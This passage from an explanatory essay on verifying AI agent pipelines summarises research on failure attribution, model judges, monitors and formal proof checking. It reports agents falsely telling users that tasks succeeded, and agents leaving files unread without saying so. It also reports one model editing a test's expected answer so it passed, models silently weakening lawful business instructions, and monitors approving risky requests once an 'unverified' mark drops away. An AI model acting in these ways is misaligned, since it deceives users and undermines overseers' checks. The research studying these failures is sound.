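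Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by making the check cover more moves. When the votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and then voted on what these predictions implied for the disputed move. This helps because a wrong move can look correct on its own but lead to a contradiction a few moves later. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. Different models also had difficulty with different moves, so adding a second model might catch errors that repeated votes from the first would miss.

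### Finding the fault

Retrying after a failed final check doesn't fix a lasting fault, such as the faulty processor core at Facebook, so someone has to find it. Intermediate checks narrow the search. If an agent checks its work every 20 steps, the fault is in the 20 steps before the first failed check, unless an earlier check missed it.

Many agent systems log what each agent did but not whether it was right, so someone has to find the fault by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this, using Who&When, a new dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. For each run, human experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.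 The best automated method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

Accuracy has improved since then, mostly on short runs. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) start from the final result and trace back through the handoffs that contributed to it, so the model reads only the relevant parts of the log. In November 2026 they reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5, using this method, found the responsible agent in 69.6% of the Who&When runs and the exact step in 46.2%. GLM-5.3-Flash found the step in 46.7%. Both models were given the correct answer to the original task, which users of a real system often lack.

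*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 90.9%, on a newer dataset called Who&When Pro. To build this dataset, researchers planted a single error in each of thousands of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). These labels are more trustworthy than an expert's opinion because the planted error is known to have caused the failure. On TraceElephant, a dataset of natural failures, the same method found the right step only 27.1% of the time. The table compares these results with Luo and colleagues' results on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of very long runs.

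| Failed runs | Average number of steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | 6 | 90.9% |
| Who&When, shorter runs | 9 | 52.4% |
| TraceElephant | 27 | 27.1% |
| Who&When, longer runs | 52 | 32.8% |
| LongRCA | 156 | 23.6% |

Planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones, but the two datasets that Duan and colleagues used also differ in other ways. The runs in Who&When Pro are much shorter, so there are fewer steps to choose from. The method also learns from labelled failed runs, and Who&When Pro provided 6,257 of them, compared with 218 in TraceElephant.

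Using a more capable model without a special method doesn't solve the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models directly, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to find the faulty step. The models found it in 43% to 52% of the shorter Who&When runs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small models. On the shorter runs, the classifier for Qwen 7B found the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt given to the same model. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains information about the fault that doesn't appear in their answers, although the classifiers, unlike the prompts, had labelled examples to learn from.

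Part of the difficulty is that a failed run can contain several mistakes, some of them harmless and others only repeats of an earlier one. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Anyone working backwards from the wrong answer will find the same error at several steps, but only one agent introduced it.

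Guo and colleagues therefore audit the handoffs between steps. For each step, their system picks up to two earlier steps that the step seems to depend on and checks whether the agent used their information faithfully. These audits raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points compared with only recording the dependencies. On three of the datasets, auditing 13% to 23% of the handoffs worked at least as well as auditing all of them.

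However, an audit can flag a decision that didn't cause the failure. In one set of runs with planted errors, 59.5% of the decisions that the audit flagged as a new error were the decisive one. In the natural failures of Who&When, only 11.9% were. An agent that checks a handoff during the work has the same trouble recognising errors, but it doesn't have to decide which of them was decisive. It can reject the work and ask for it to be redone.

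Rerunning the task from a suspected step would give better evidence, but a single rerun proves little because agents behave differently each time. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), a study of agents that write software, concludes that the effect of a single step is measurable in principle but would take more replaying than is practical. The results of intermediate checks are therefore worth recording during the run, even when the final check keeps every faulty result from reaching the user.

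### Is verification part of the structure?

*VReAct* proposes an agent design in which verification is part of the structure rather than an optimisation. Each level of a task is paired with a check at the same level: single steps, the way the steps fit together, and the final answer. If a check fails, the agent redoes only the level at fault, and if the retries run out, it reports which check it could not pass. Wherever possible, the checks are "gates", rules in ordinary program code that take almost no computation to run. A "judge", a call to a language model, handles questions that no rule can settle.

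The paper's pilot study used a small language model and five questions, each requiring a chain of four facts. Two versions of the agent had no verification, and neither produced an answer in any of its ten runs. They either reached a limit of 12 steps or, without that limit, repeated the same action until the company hosting the model refused further requests. A version with gates answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Its second pass through the questions exactly repeated the first, so it answered four of the five questions correctly. Across the study, gates produced eight of the nine successful corrections, and a judge produced the other.

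The pilot can't show that verification caused the improvement, because the versions with gates also had "guards", which control the agent's loop without judging whether anything is correct. One guard stops the agent from carrying out the same action twice, and according to the paper, this alone might have prevented the endless repetition.

The results also give little support for checking every step. The successful version did not divide the question into subtasks, so it checked only the answer to the whole question. When the agent had to plan a series of subtasks first, it answered correctly in only one run out of ten, even with gates on the plan and on each subtask. *VReAct* attributes this to the missing middle level, since the pilot did not check how the subtasks fitted together.

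One of its examples supports this explanation. The agent had to find the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a certain continent for England. Its second subtask returned a person's name, but in the third the agent treated that name as a region and searched for whoever had explored its coast. Every result was present, of the expected type and supported by a retrieved text, so every step check passed. A simple rule that compared the type of each result with the type the next subtask needed would have stopped the agent there. Instead, the agent searched until its budget ran out, so there was no final answer to check. The user lost time but did not receive a wrong answer.

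This failure fits the end-to-end argument, because the missing check would have saved work and located the fault. Most of the proposed design fits it too, since it keeps a check of the final answer against the original request. The disagreement is partly about the word "optimisation", which can suggest something optional. Meyerson and colleagues could not have solved their puzzle by checking only at the end, however good that check was. Under the end-to-end argument, voting on each move was still a performance measure, because it affected whether the system could finish, not whether a final check would have accepted a wrong solution.

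A real conflict arises only where the final check misses errors. *VReAct* gives a reason to expect such misses with more capable models. In a few informal runs, larger models stopped repeating themselves and gave fluent answers, some of them wrong. No gate rejected these answers. A judge rejected some of them, but a judge will also miss some errors.

A designer can tell which situation applies by running the same tasks with and without the intermediate checks. If the accepted results are equally good and only the resources used differ, the checks are an optimisation. If more of the accepted results are wrong without them, the final check is missing errors that the intermediate checks catch. The pilot data don't allow this comparison, because none of the 47 runs ended in a wrong answer.

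## What the final check compares the result with

Every check needs a reference to compare the result with. File transfer has an unusually good one, because the copy at B should be identical to the original at A. If their checksums match, the copy is almost certainly right.

People usually want AI agents to turn what they are given into something else. For example, a firm that wants to know why customers complained gives an agent thousands of complaints and expects a short report. Many different reports would be right, and a checksum of the complaints can't show whether the agent's report is one of them.

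Let *R* be the set of results that would give the user what they asked for, and *A* the set of results that the check accepts. A miss is a result in *A* but not in *R*, and a false alarm is one in *R* but not in *A*. In a file transfer, *R* contains a single file, and *A* contains every file with the same checksum, which is a tiny fraction of all possible files. For the report, *R* is large and nobody can write it down, so a simple rule will accept some bad reports or reject some good ones. But a large *R* isn't always a problem, because some tasks have endless right answers and a computer can still recognise all of them.

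### An exact statement

Proving a theorem is a task of this kind. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check each step. A theorem can have any number of proofs, and Lean accepts any proof in which every step follows from the earlier ones.

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, and the agents wrote all the other statements and all the proofs. The work took eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines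 of Lean.

According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University that keeps a graph of all the statements and shows which ones each proof relies on. The platform checks each submitted proof separately, on the assumption that the statements it relies on are true. An agent can therefore prove one theorem from three others that nobody has proved yet, while other agents work on those three.

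Other agents usually reviewed whether a new statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews caught several false statements early. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement at 10:10 a.m. By 12:54 p.m., the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch of the argument that contained it.

The reviews also let some false statements through. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove another) because it had argued that a particular case worked instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone wrote a proof that relied on the lemma. That evening, an agent objected to another lemma that had passed review. The reviewer had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side of an equation. Less than three hours earlier, a Claude agent had made the same kind of mistake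 in its own work and corrected it.

If nobody had noticed these errors, Lean would have rejected every attempted proof of the false lemmas. Any theorem that needed them, including the goal, would have stayed unproved until an agent found the mistake or another route. A lemma can also be true but too weak for its purpose, and then the proof that relies on it fails. Either way the agents would have lost time, but they could not have ended up with a false theorem. The reviews were an optimisation in the sense of the end-to-end argument, although the project might never have finished without them.

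The platform's own checks could not guarantee the whole proof either. Suppose the proof of theorem X relies on theorem Y, and the proof of Y relies on X. Each proof passes if the platform assumes the other theorem is true, yet neither theorem has been proved. When the platform marked the goal as proved, a team member asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent answered that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

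The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, outside the platform. This recheck was meant to confirm that each proof matched its statement, that it used only Lean's three standard axioms and the statements it declared, and that the proofs did not rely on one another in a circle. It passed. A day later, the team built everything as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if any proof had been missing or the theorem had depended on a fourth axiom.

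The team also ran two checking programs written by other people. One confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file, which used only definitions from Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. It then ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check on whether a proof is valid. The other program, an independent rewrite of the kernel in a different programming language, also accepted the proof.

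| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Agents review each new statement | Agents waste time trying to prove false statements |
| The platform checks each proof separately | Agents build on faulty proofs, and the errors appear only at the end |
| The team compiles the whole proof | A circular argument or a hidden assumption gets through |
| A program compares the goal with the reference file | A valid proof of a different theorem gets through |
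| A second kernel checks the proof | A bug in the first kernel lets an invalid proof through |

The first two checks save work, and the other three support the claim that the theorem is proved. Someone who wants to rely on the result needs to trust the kernels, the axioms and the definitions in Mathlib, and to see that one line correctly states Fermat's Last Theorem, but doesn't have to read 13 million lines of Lean.

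Comparing the result with the one-line goal is enough only for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project that is also formalizing the theorem, but as a library that mathematicians can read and reuse. As a library of that kind, the agents' proof has serious faults. Many of its famous intermediate theorems are restricted versions that cover only what this proof needs, and about two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat one from another file. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed. The theorem is still proved despite these faults, and Lean's kernel does not detect them.

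### An original to return to

Most documents have no one-line goal that a computer can verify. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests editing anyway, by having a model make an edit and then undo it in a separate session. If the model does both perfectly, the document returns to its original content, so the original can serve as the reference.

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one, ordered by date. The documents are a few pages long, and the model also receives other documents on the same topic that it doesn't need.

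A checksum would be too strict here, because the returned document may differ in ways that don't matter. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content and compares it with the original. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten edits in a row, each followed by its reversal, for a total of 20 interactions. The table shows how much of the original content the three best models and one older model preserved, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one edit and its reversal lowered the score by ten points or more.

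| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in only 11 of the 52 fields.

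In individual runs, a model often returns a document almost perfectly several times and then loses 10 to 30 points at once, although the averages make the decline look gradual. These large losses account for about 80% of the total damage. An intermediate check that detected only large losses could therefore prevent most of the damage, if it had something to compare the document with.

Even in the benchmark, the original is a reference for only part of the task. Suppose a model puts a hotel bill in the file for food. When it merges the files again, the bill returns to its old place and the accounts match the original. The score measures whether the content survived, not whether the model sorted it correctly, so a model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score. To see whether models were taking this shortcut, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. In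 about 94% of them the model had carried out at least part of the instruction, but in 17% it had carried out only part. An unfinished edit is probably easier to undo, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well the models did.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification Microsoft Research published in May 2026, describes the benchmark as a stress test of whether content survives when nobody checks the work between steps, not a measure of whether users get what they want. The experiment with tools used a simple agent, which did slightly worse than models without tools. Microsoft Research notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and tools made for particular fields.

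Despite the good results for Python, agents can still have trouble developing software through many rounds of requests. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents worked on the same program over successive rounds, and their pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 7.7% in the tenth. When the researchers tested the rounds individually, the pass rate stayed between 52% and 57% from the third round to the eighth. Much of the decline therefore came from problems that the agents had carried over from their own earlier work, rather than from harder requests.

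### Partial references

Users rarely ask an agent to undo its work, so a check can seldom use the original in this way. A designer can still list conditions that every correct result must meet. Each condition removes some faulty results from *A*, but faulty results that meet them all still pass.

Some conditions are easy to test but exclude very little. *PatchWrite* (2026) planted faults in 24 scientific manuscripts, which AI had drafted in a typesetting language, and compared ways of repairing them. All the repaired manuscripts compiled, meaning the typesetting program could turn them into finished documents. But one method damaged lines that contained no planted fault, while another left such lines alone. A check that only tested whether the manuscripts compiled would have rated the two methods equally.

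Counting is another simple test. A program can confirm that a recipe still has twelve ingredients without checking what they are. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models lose content mostly through deletion, which a count often reveals. The strongest models mostly keep the items but get them wrong, so the count is still right. A partial check that worked well with an old model may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

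Agents that reread their own work have a similar difficulty. In *DocOps* (2026), which tests agents on complex office documents, the most common failure was not verifying the specific things the task required. Agents looked over the edited document, but less precisely than the task demanded. Some made the requested change but destroyed formulas, validation rules or bookmarks elsewhere in the file.

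The final check on an editing task must confirm that the requested change was made and that everything else stayed the same. Testing only for the change would miss damage elsewhere in the document, while an agent that did nothing would pass a test of preservation alone. *WordEval* (2026) tests for both in Microsoft Word documents. An agent using Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the cases, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people on the same tasks. The other seven systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%.

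These results also suggest that newer models do considerably better than those in DELEGATE-52, although the tasks are different and much shorter. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) compares old and new models more directly, on the same edits to programs that describe 3D objects. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two of the best models in DELEGATE-52, averaged 34.3 and 40.1 across the benchmark's six scores. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, averaged 67.6. Errors have become rarer but are still too common for a user to accept every edit unchecked.

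### Judgement by a model or a person

Nobody can list all the conditions that make a report on customer complaints a good answer to the firm's question, so someone has to read the report and decide whether it is one. Designers of agent pipelines often use a model judge for this.

A judge can miss errors even when it has a complete reference. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of documents from their experiment, each made up of the original and the version that came back, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how closely their meaning matched. Across 9,851 pairs, the rank correlation between its ratings and the scores from the researchers' own programs was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.47 in the roughly 4,600 pairs where the two documents were of similar length, so that missing text was not an obvious clue.

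Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. The judge accounted for about 40% of the variation in the full sample and 22% in the harder pairs. A simple count of changed characters did almost as well on the harder pairs, with a correlation of about 0.40. The judge's errors tended to be misses, in which it gave high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious mistakes, though the correlation doesn't measure how often this happened.

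*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about how AI agents had failed people, gives a more direct estimate. Human annotators labelled the kinds of failure in each post, and the researchers tested whether a model could do the same. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the labels, and 81% of the labels it applied were right, with both figures averaged across the kinds of failure. The older GPT-5.1 did better on the same sample. The researchers counted only labels that the model gave with a confidence of at least 0.7. A lower threshold would probably have found more failures but raised more false alarms.

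Recognising failures in a user's complaint is a different task from finding them in finished work before anyone has noticed a problem. But if a judge at the end of the ten-stage pipeline also missed 46% of faulty results, 23.6% of accepted results would be faulty, compared with 40.1% without a final check. The judge would be worth having, but the user would still have to treat each accepted result with suspicion.

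A judge can also give different verdicts on the same work. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) used a Claude Opus model to judge the kind of slide decks that investment banks prepare for clients, and repeated 34 of the verdicts. Seven came out differently, all on decks with middling scores, so an agent that can resubmit the same work has more chances to get a faulty deck accepted. Suppose a judge accepts a particular faulty deck 20% of the time, with each verdict independent of the others. If the agent submits the deck up to five times, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. A checksum does not have this weakness, because the same file always gives the same result. A designer who uses a judge should let the agent resubmit only work that it has changed, or treat the first verdict as final.

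A stricter judge is not necessarily better. In 153 verdicts during development, the banking judge never rated a deck ready to send as it was. A pipeline that required that verdict would have let no bad decks through, but it would have delivered no decks at all. The judge's scores were more useful than its verdicts, and the average score rose from 63.3 to 76.8 over the first four rounds of development. However, according to the study, the scores can't show whether the later changes made the decks better by professional standards. Developers who keep adjusting a system to raise one judge's scores may be fitting it to that judge's preferences.

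Human experts can be excellent judges, but they can be slow. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians examined it intensively, and after two months one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles and a former student took about a year to repair it. Few users of an agent pipeline can spend months checking each result. People and models judge more reliably when they have something specific to look for, so a designer can improve a judge by replacing "is this report good?" with narrower questions. For the complaints report, a judge could trace each figure back to the complaints and check that the conclusions follow from the figures.

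### Errors in the reference

Narrow questions help only if they are the right ones. A specification describes what a result should be like. If it is wrong, work that follows the mistake will pass every check based on that specification.

Suppose the orchestrator in the complaints pipeline takes "last year" to mean the calendar year, when the manager meant the financial year. It passes this interpretation on to the other agents and to a judge. The agents gather, sort and count complaints from the wrong period without error, and the judge approves the report. A second judge with the same specification would approve it too, because only a check against what the manager meant could reveal the problem.

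We can add wrong specifications to the earlier calculation. Let *s* be the share of tasks with a wrong specification, and *f* the share of accepted results that don't meet the specification they were given. Suppose the check accepts the same share of results whether the specification is right or wrong, and a result made under a wrong specification is never what the user wanted. Then the total share of accepted results that are faulty is *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*. With the ten-stage pipeline and a final check that misses 20% of faulty results, *f* is 11.8%. If 5% of specifications are wrong, the total is 16.2%. A perfect check would reduce *f* to zero, but the total would still be 5%.

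The Fermat project was well protected against this problem. The agents wrote tens of thousands of statements, each a specification for another agent, and some were wrong. But Lean also checked how the statements fitted together, so a wrong one could not support the final theorem. Only an error in the one-line goal could have caused a false result. The complaints pipeline has no such protection. If the counting agent is given a wrong instruction, it still produces a number, and the writing agent will put that number in the report.

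An agent can also change the specification as it works. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instruction without mentioning it in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The rate for the other 13 models together was 5.8%. Two of the strongest models available had the highest rates, so more capable models will not necessarily solve this problem.

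A later check will catch such a change if it compares the draft with the client's original instruction. The drafting agent's summary of that instruction may contain the same change, so a check against the summary could miss it. A final check should therefore use the request as the person made it, not as relayed by the agents whose work is being tested.

Wrong specifications can also cause false alarms. *Agent Mesh* (2026) lists several from a system in which agents build software. In one case, the system had misdiagnosed a defect and allowed the repairing agent to read and change only certain files, but the defect was in a different file. The agent worked for 107 turns without making one acceptable change, and the system lost the component. In another case, a check for unfinished code rejected a standard coding pattern 16 times across four services. Retrying could not help in either case,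 because the system would block the right answer every time.

This gives an agent a reason to tamper with the reference. If the agent that does the work can also edit the test, a pass is very little evidence that the work is correct. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated programming contest in which the organising committee had supplied a test with a wrong expected answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the expected answer in the committee's file from 9 to 0, and the test passed. Claude Opus 5.5 then took over, restored the file, told the coach that the test had passed only with the edited version, and handed in the work with the test still failing. The expected answer did need correcting, but that was for the committee or the contest director to decide.

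The result of a check can depend on how it defines an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) compared teams of agents that shared their messages with teams that did not. The judge initially counted every false statement in an agent's output, including those the agent only attributed to a teammate. In a small set of trials with Claude Fable 5.1, sharing messages raised the error rate by 0.29 under that definition, but lowered it by 0.13 when the judge counted only what the agents themselves asserted. A second judge found the same reversal, which suggests that it came from the change in definition rather than the choice of judge.

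One way to find such mistakes is to write the specification twice, independently, and compare the two versions. The Fermat team did this when it derived Mathlib's statement of the theorem from its own. If the team's one-line statement had contained a mistake, the derivation would probably have failed. Ordinary requests don't allow a formal derivation, but settling a few examples before the work begins is a rough equivalent. Someone could show the manager a complaint that arrived in December and was closed in March, and ask whether it belongs in the report.

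## What the final check is able to see

A perfect reference doesn't help a final check that can't see what it is supposed to compare. In an agent pipeline, the check needs the request as the user made it, the evidence the agents relied on, and the actual effect of their work. Many checks receive only an account of these, written by the stages they are checking. If that account is wrong, the check can reason correctly and still accept a faulty result.

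### Delivered and done

The ARPANET's delivery receipts showed that a message had arrived, but not that the other computer had acted on it. To know that, the sender needed the program handling the request to reply, in the words of Saltzer and colleagues, "I did it" or "I didn't".

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also considers a receiving computer that takes responsibility for the action as soon as it accepts the message. A delivery receipt is then a promise to carry out the action, which is enough for some applications. It is not enough if the receiving program may fail or refuse, or if one action should happen only when others succeed. When someone needs both a flight and a hotel, for example, a coordinating program needs confirmation from both the airline and the hotel before either booking becomes final.

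AI agents often report a step as done when it isn't. Such a report seems to be the right kind of acknowledgement, because it comes from whoever did the work, but the 1984 argument assumes that the acknowledgement is true. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark scored each run on the final state of the database, regardless of what the agent had written. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 36% of those they told the customer that they had succeeded, for example by confirming a refund that the database did not contain. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its reasoning why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

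False reports made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats this explanation for the difference as a hypothesis, since the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested newer models on long reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every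 file. The researchers chose demanding tasks, so the rates in ordinary work may be lower.

Six of the models also did the reviews with subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts and assigns part of the work. This produced more complete reviews, but among those that remained incomplete, between 83% and 100% gave the user no warning, depending on the model. A main agent may have no evidence of its subagents' work beyond their reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation, according to which Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

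### Reading the effect instead of the account

A check can avoid this problem by examining the effect directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging 120 tasks on desktop software. A language model read the agent's record of its actions and looked at selected screenshots, while an ordinary program read the state of the application. The program's verdicts matched those of human judges on 113 tasks, and the model's matched on 95. For instance, if an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, the error is hard to see in a screenshot but obvious in the spreadsheet's data. In a case from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent that had to record one video recorded three clips and claimed success. Two other judges approved the run, but a verifier that checked the device's media store rejected it.

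Researchers disagree about whether better evidence is enough to make a model a good judge. *StructAgent* (2026) had a model pick the most credible of five completed runs. Its choices were harmful or close to random until it received structured data about the final state and a text description of the screen at each step. The paper concludes that evidence limits a judge's quality more than reasoning does. However, this evidence closely matched what the benchmark's scoring program checks, which made judging easier.

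Advani is more pessimistic. Five models acted as judges, reading transcripts of the customer-service runs, including the agents' tool outputs, and trying to tell real successes from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of the task. Advani concludes that the judges had the information but failed to use it. However, a specification describes what the database should contain, and the judges never saw its actual contents. They were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

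The judges tended to believe confident language, and four of the five did slightly better when Advani removed the agent's closing message. An agent's account can therefore mislead a judge even when the evidence is beside it. A designer could have the judge reach a verdict from the evidence before reading the account.

The final state doesn't settle every question either. An audit report can look the same whether the agent read all the files or only most of them, so Smyth and colleagues relied on the record of tool calls. Such a record is good evidence as long as it is created by the software that runs the agent rather than by the agent itself.

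### A claim without its warning

An account can also mislead a check by leaving something out. Yibo Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement*, whose pipeline experiment showed monitors approving risky requests from compressed notes, includes a simpler test of what one omission does. It uses 40 requests that would be acceptable with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a data dashboard. A monitor reads each request under four conditions:

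| Condition | What the note adds to the request |
|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing about authorisation |
| Marked | "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized" |
| Mark lost | "this action is authorized" |
| Verified | "VERIFIED: this action is authorized" |

Only a verified authorisation should be enough for approval. The next table gives the average approval rate of all eleven monitors.

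| Monitor | No claim | Marked | Mark lost | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
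| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the note lost its "unverified" mark, approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Most monitors then approved the requests about as often as when the authorisation was marked as verified. The "unverified" mark had little effect on some monitors even when it was present. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the requests when nobody claimed authorisation, and 99% when the note contained a claim marked as unverified.

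The loss can happen without an attacker. Hu had five models compress 50 notes each for storage in memory, and two stronger models judged whether the warning was still there. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the stored notes presented the authorisation as settled. Ordinary summaries lost the warning less often, in 10% to 13% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B kept it in all 12 summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes, so a model that handles one kind of handoff well may fail at another.

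In the full pipeline, where the monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky requests, the warning had disappeared from only 15 of the 40 risky notes. From the averages for those 15 and for all 40, we can calculate the approval rate for the 25 notes in which it had survived:

| Monitor | Original marked notes | After the pipeline, warning survived | After the pipeline, warning lost | Warning lost, then added back at the end |
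|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 79% | 85% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 63% | 73% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 50% | 68% | 41% |

Even where the warning survived, the monitors approved at least half of the risky requests. In 11 of the 15 notes that had lost the warning, the claim of authorisation had disappeared too, so the monitors were approving requests with neither. Adding a warning at the end of the note undid only about a fifth to two-fifths of the rise. A warning right next to the claim seemed to work better, but Hu could compare the two positions in only four notes.

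The original mark was not a good safeguard either. With it, Qwen2.5-14B was the only monitor that refused all 16 safe requests, which were routine tasks such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar, but it also refused all the risky ones. After the pipeline, it approved every safe request and 57% of the risky ones, so it distinguished between the two kinds better than before. The other two monitors did so less well after the pipeline.

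Hu also instructed the monitors to accept only verified authorisation. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. But Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many legitimate requests with verified authorisation, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B losing the mark had an even larger effect than before.

Nine of the eleven monitors were small models, but stronger models still show the tendency to some degree. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, but less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

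### Verifying a chain of agents

If the final check has to rely on the agents' account, a designer might try to make each agent's work verifiable. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) examines one way to do this. A verifier reruns the agent's declared model on the recorded input, with the same settings, and compares the new output with the agent's original. A large difference suggests that the agent used another model or altered the result.

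Suppose agent A passes its work to B, and B passes its work to C. Nobody can replay B, perhaps because its model gives a different answer every time. An attacker who controls B could send C anything. A successful replay of C shows that C processed its input faithfully, but that input may be false. The same is true of every agent after C.

Zhou states this as a theorem about a chain that starts with a trusted person and continues through agents 1 to *n*. If agent *k* is the first that nobody can replay, nobody can trace the output of any later agent back to the person through verified work, even if each later agent passes its own replay.

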